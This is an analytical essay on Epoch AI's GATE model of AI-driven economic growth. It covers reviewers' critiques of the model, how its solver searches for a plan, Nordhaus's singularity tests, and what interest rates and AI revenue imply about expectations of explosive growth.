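The complaint about arbitrary inputs applies to GATE at least as strongly as to DICE. GATE's training requirement comes from comparisons with brains and evolution, and several of its technical defaults went out of date within two years. The discount rate probably matters less than in DICE, because raising it from 3 to 7 percent cuts the weight of a benefit ten years away by only a third, but divides the weight of a benefit a century away by 55. Errors in an AI model should also become apparent sooner, since some of its predictions are for 2027 rather than 2100.

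Pindyck's claim that a modeler can get almost any result fits GATE less well, since growth still took off when Benzell chose the highest training requirement on the website. In GATE's standard version, AI always becomes able to do everything eventually, so many runs can produce similar results because they share that assumption.

The defence of models as disciplined scenarios works for GATE when people use the model to find where they disagree. Someone who expects AI to take over a third of human tasks within five years, but growth to stay at 3 percent, has to say which step in the model they reject. They might think that displaced workers won't find other work, that tasks are very poor substitutes for each other, or that firms will be slow to use what AI can do. This is a good reason to build such models, but it doesn't support a figure like 23 percent growth in 2027.

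### The reviews by Golub and Greenblatt

In a review for Epoch AI, Ben Golub recommended publishing the *GATE* paper and expected its account of technological progress to become a benchmark. He praised its treatment of physical limits and bottlenecks, which he thinks technology leaders often neglect.

Golub's most important criticism is that GATE keeps the substitution parameter, ρ, constant. AI that handles routine work makes experienced professionals more valuable, but a better system might supervise or replace them. He thinks many of GATE's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed between parts of the economy.

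He also asked what would happen if today's exponential progress were the early part of a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and levels off near a ceiling. Software progress in GATE already slows earlier than that. After a hundredfold gain, the ceiling alone has halved the growth rate of GATE's software, whereas a logistic curve with the same ceiling would still be growing at 99 percent of its original rate. Switching to a logistic curve would therefore slow software progress in the model only if the ceiling were much lower.

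Ryan Greenblatt, the reviewer who objected to the missing research feedback, criticized GATE from the opposite direction. In comments for Epoch AI, based on about three hours with the paper, he said GATE captures how automation pays for new chip factories better than earlier models do. But he also complained that it in effect ignores superhuman AI, a complaint that applies to more than research. Very capable systems might also build chip factories much faster, or even find a way around the existing supply chain. Users can shorten GATE's adjustment timescale for computing from two years to one, but it then stays at one year however capable AI becomes.

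A preset that sets many inputs to extreme values at once should cover nearly every view that differs from Epoch AI's only in the input values. Since even the 95th-percentile preset was too conservative for Greenblatt, his disagreement is mostly about the model's structure. Golub also disagrees mostly about structure, but he wants more detail about how people work with AI, while Greenblatt wants more about AI that outperforms people.

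### How the program finds a solution

The simulation never finished for one combination of settings that Greenblatt tried. The program searches for the best plan using gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each decision would affect welfare, then adjusts all the decisions to increase it. The search stops when the gains become tiny or it reaches a step limit.

*GATE* describes two built-in checks on the result. One solves the problem again with far fewer choices, such as one set of decisions for the whole period before automation and another for partial automation. If this simpler plan produces more welfare than the detailed one, the main search must have stopped before finding the best plan. A detailed plan that passes this check may still not be the best.

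The other check deals with very rich households, whose welfare rises so little with extra consumption that the search has little to guide it. The program solves a version in which extra consumption above some threshold adds more to welfare, then scores the resulting plan with the original formula. If that plan scores higher than the original solution, the flat part of the formula had kept the search from finding a better plan.

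Three parameters can make the solver unstable:

- **Substitution between tasks (ρ).** The trouble comes when ρ is very negative or almost zero. (The paper says that both extremes make tasks near-perfect complements, but a value near zero actually means an elasticity near one.)
- **Relative risk aversion (η).** Very high values and values extremely close to one both cause problems. At 6, the top of the allowed range, a tenfold rise in consumption already brings 99.999 percent of the welfare gain that unlimited consumption would.
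- **The FLOP gap.** If it is too narrow, automation comes in jumps that the search handles badly.

People who doubt GATE's results are especially likely to change ρ and the FLOP gap, so a surprising result from a sensitivity run may reflect a failed search rather than the model's economics. Epoch AI advises users to change the settings slightly and check whether the results change a lot.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

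Economists can also look for signs of explosive growth in ordinary statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) proposes tests for an "economic singularity", which it defines as growth above 20 percent a year. Its model combines labour with rapidly improving information capital, such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, information capital comes to dominate production. Since it also produces more of itself, growth accelerates without limit. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year, growth rises beyond the range of the paper's chart after about 70 years.

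The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues Nordhaus's tests, using three of his six indicators and adding others, such as interest rates and electricity generation.

| Expected sign | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous, close to one | Not included, hard to measure |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
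| Rising share of income for capital | Positive, but a singularity is about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Accelerating rise of capital relative to output | Negative | Not included, direction unclear |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive, but more than 100 years away | Strong on one measure, mild on two |
| Rapid productivity growth that statistics miss | Negative | Not included, hard to measure |

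Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He extrapolated the recent rise in capital's share of income, 0.47 percentage points a year, and found that the share would reach 80 percent around 2100. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent at that level.

Stanford's tracker rates none of its twelve indicators as decisive evidence of a transformation, two as strong, four as mild and six as neutral. Output and productivity growth are both neutral. An indicator counts as mild evidence if it is above the 80th percentile of what earlier data would predict, and as strong evidence if it reaches the 95th. By chance alone, two or three of the twelve would be rated mild or higher, whereas six were. But several of them measure similar things, and the tracker compares each one with its 2010 trend level, so an old trend that simply continues also counts as evidence, as it does for both strong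 indicators.

These tests are better for confirming an acceleration than for predicting one. A straight-line projection gives too late a date if the process speeds up. The elasticity test is also barely relevant to GATE, where tasks are complements and growth accelerates because AI automates more of them.

### What interest rates imply

Bond prices depend on what investors expect, so they might give an earlier signal. A household that saves one unit of consumption loses c^(−η) of welfare today, where c is its consumption and η its relative risk aversion. Next year it gets back 1 + r units, where r is the real interest rate. Each of these is worth less if its consumption has risen to c′, and the household discounts the future at the rate β. It is willing to save a little more until

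c^(−η) = e^(−β) × (1 + r) × c′^(−η)

Taking logarithms, with g for the growth of consumption per person, gives approximately the same rule as for the return that GATE's planner requires:

r = β + η × g

With GATE's defaults and growth of 23 percent, the implied interest rate is 5 + 1.45 × 23, or about 38 percent (42 percent with exact yearly compounding). GATE itself has no interest rate, because its planner doesn't borrow from anyone.

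Actual rates are far below that. Stanford's tracker uses ten-year inflation-protected US Treasury bonds, whose yields have stayed below 5 percent since the bonds were first sold in 1997. In July 2026, the tracker rated the yields as elevated but not clearly outside their historical range. GATE's defaults imply a rate of 7.9 percent even at today's growth of about 2 percent, so comparing changes in rates is fairer. Going from 2 to 23 percent growth should add about 30 percentage points to the rate.

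Fear of extinction should raise rates too, because people who may not survive have less reason to save. In the formula, a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent adds about one percentage point. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore argue that interest rates can help forecast advanced AI whether it turns out well or badly. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains that this should affect even assets with no direct connection to AI, such as Treasury bonds. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

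A third possibility is that investors consider a boom possible but unlikely. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance that consumption grows by 23 percent a year for the next decade, and otherwise expect 2 percent. By the same formula, the ten-year rate rises by only about one percentage point. Investors would be much richer after a boom and would value the bond's payment much less, so the boom case adds almost nothing to the bond's price today. The price therefore falls by about 10 percent, or 1 percent for each year until the bond matures. If the chance of a boom were 50 percent, the rate would rise by 6.5 points. Current yields are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect GATE's default scenario, but weak evidence that they rule it out.

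Wachter and Wachter get a similar result from a fuller model. They infer long-term growth of about 7 percent a year from AI companies' investment, but the risk-free rate in the model rises by only about half a percentage point because the boom is so uncertain. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by three percentage points.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The formula assumes that an extra dollar means less to people who have more. But if growth brings new or much better products, such as a cure for a disease, a dollar may buy something more valuable in the future than it does now. People would then have a reason to save, which could keep interest rates low before a boom.

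Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, supposes that wealth has strategic value when advanced AI arrives, so households compete to build it beforehand. They accept lower returns on productive capital, but interest rates could rise well before any breakthrough. If so, today's low rates would be stronger evidence that few investors expect one soon. A rise would still be hard to interpret, since government deficits and heavy borrowing for data centres can also push rates up.

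### Task automation and AI revenue

GATE also predicts how many tasks AI can do, which should change before growth does. But no statistical agency measures this, and the Anthropic Institute's figures for mid-2026 differ tenfold depending on whether they include all the tasks AI affects or only the work people do with it. Computing's share of world output in the 2000s can't test GATE either, because Epoch AI used it to choose the model's starting value.

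Revenue is easier to measure but harder to interpret. If every kind of labour earns what it adds to output, GATE's production function gives AI the following share of income:

AI's share = 0.65 × f × a^ρ / (f × a^ρ + 1 − f)

Here f is the share of tasks AI does, and a is the ratio of the labour that goes into each of these tasks to the labour that goes into each human task. Since ρ is negative, AI earns less as it becomes more abundant. Import AI quoted an estimate that the US AI sector's output in 2025 was roughly 0.8 percent of GDP. That figure fits an economy in which AI does 10 percent of tasks with 28 times as much labour on each, but it fits equally well if AI does 30 percent of tasks with 220 times as much.

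Price data can help separate these cases. The sector's revenue rose even though its quality-adjusted output grew about 27-fold in a year. If AI had already been doing a fixed set of tasks by itself, this increase would, by the formula, have cut its share of income by almost nine tenths. In GATE's terms, AI must therefore have been taking over new tasks, or replacing people on tasks they still shared with it. The number of tasks is much less certain, because inferring it depends on ρ and on how the output estimate adjusts for quality.
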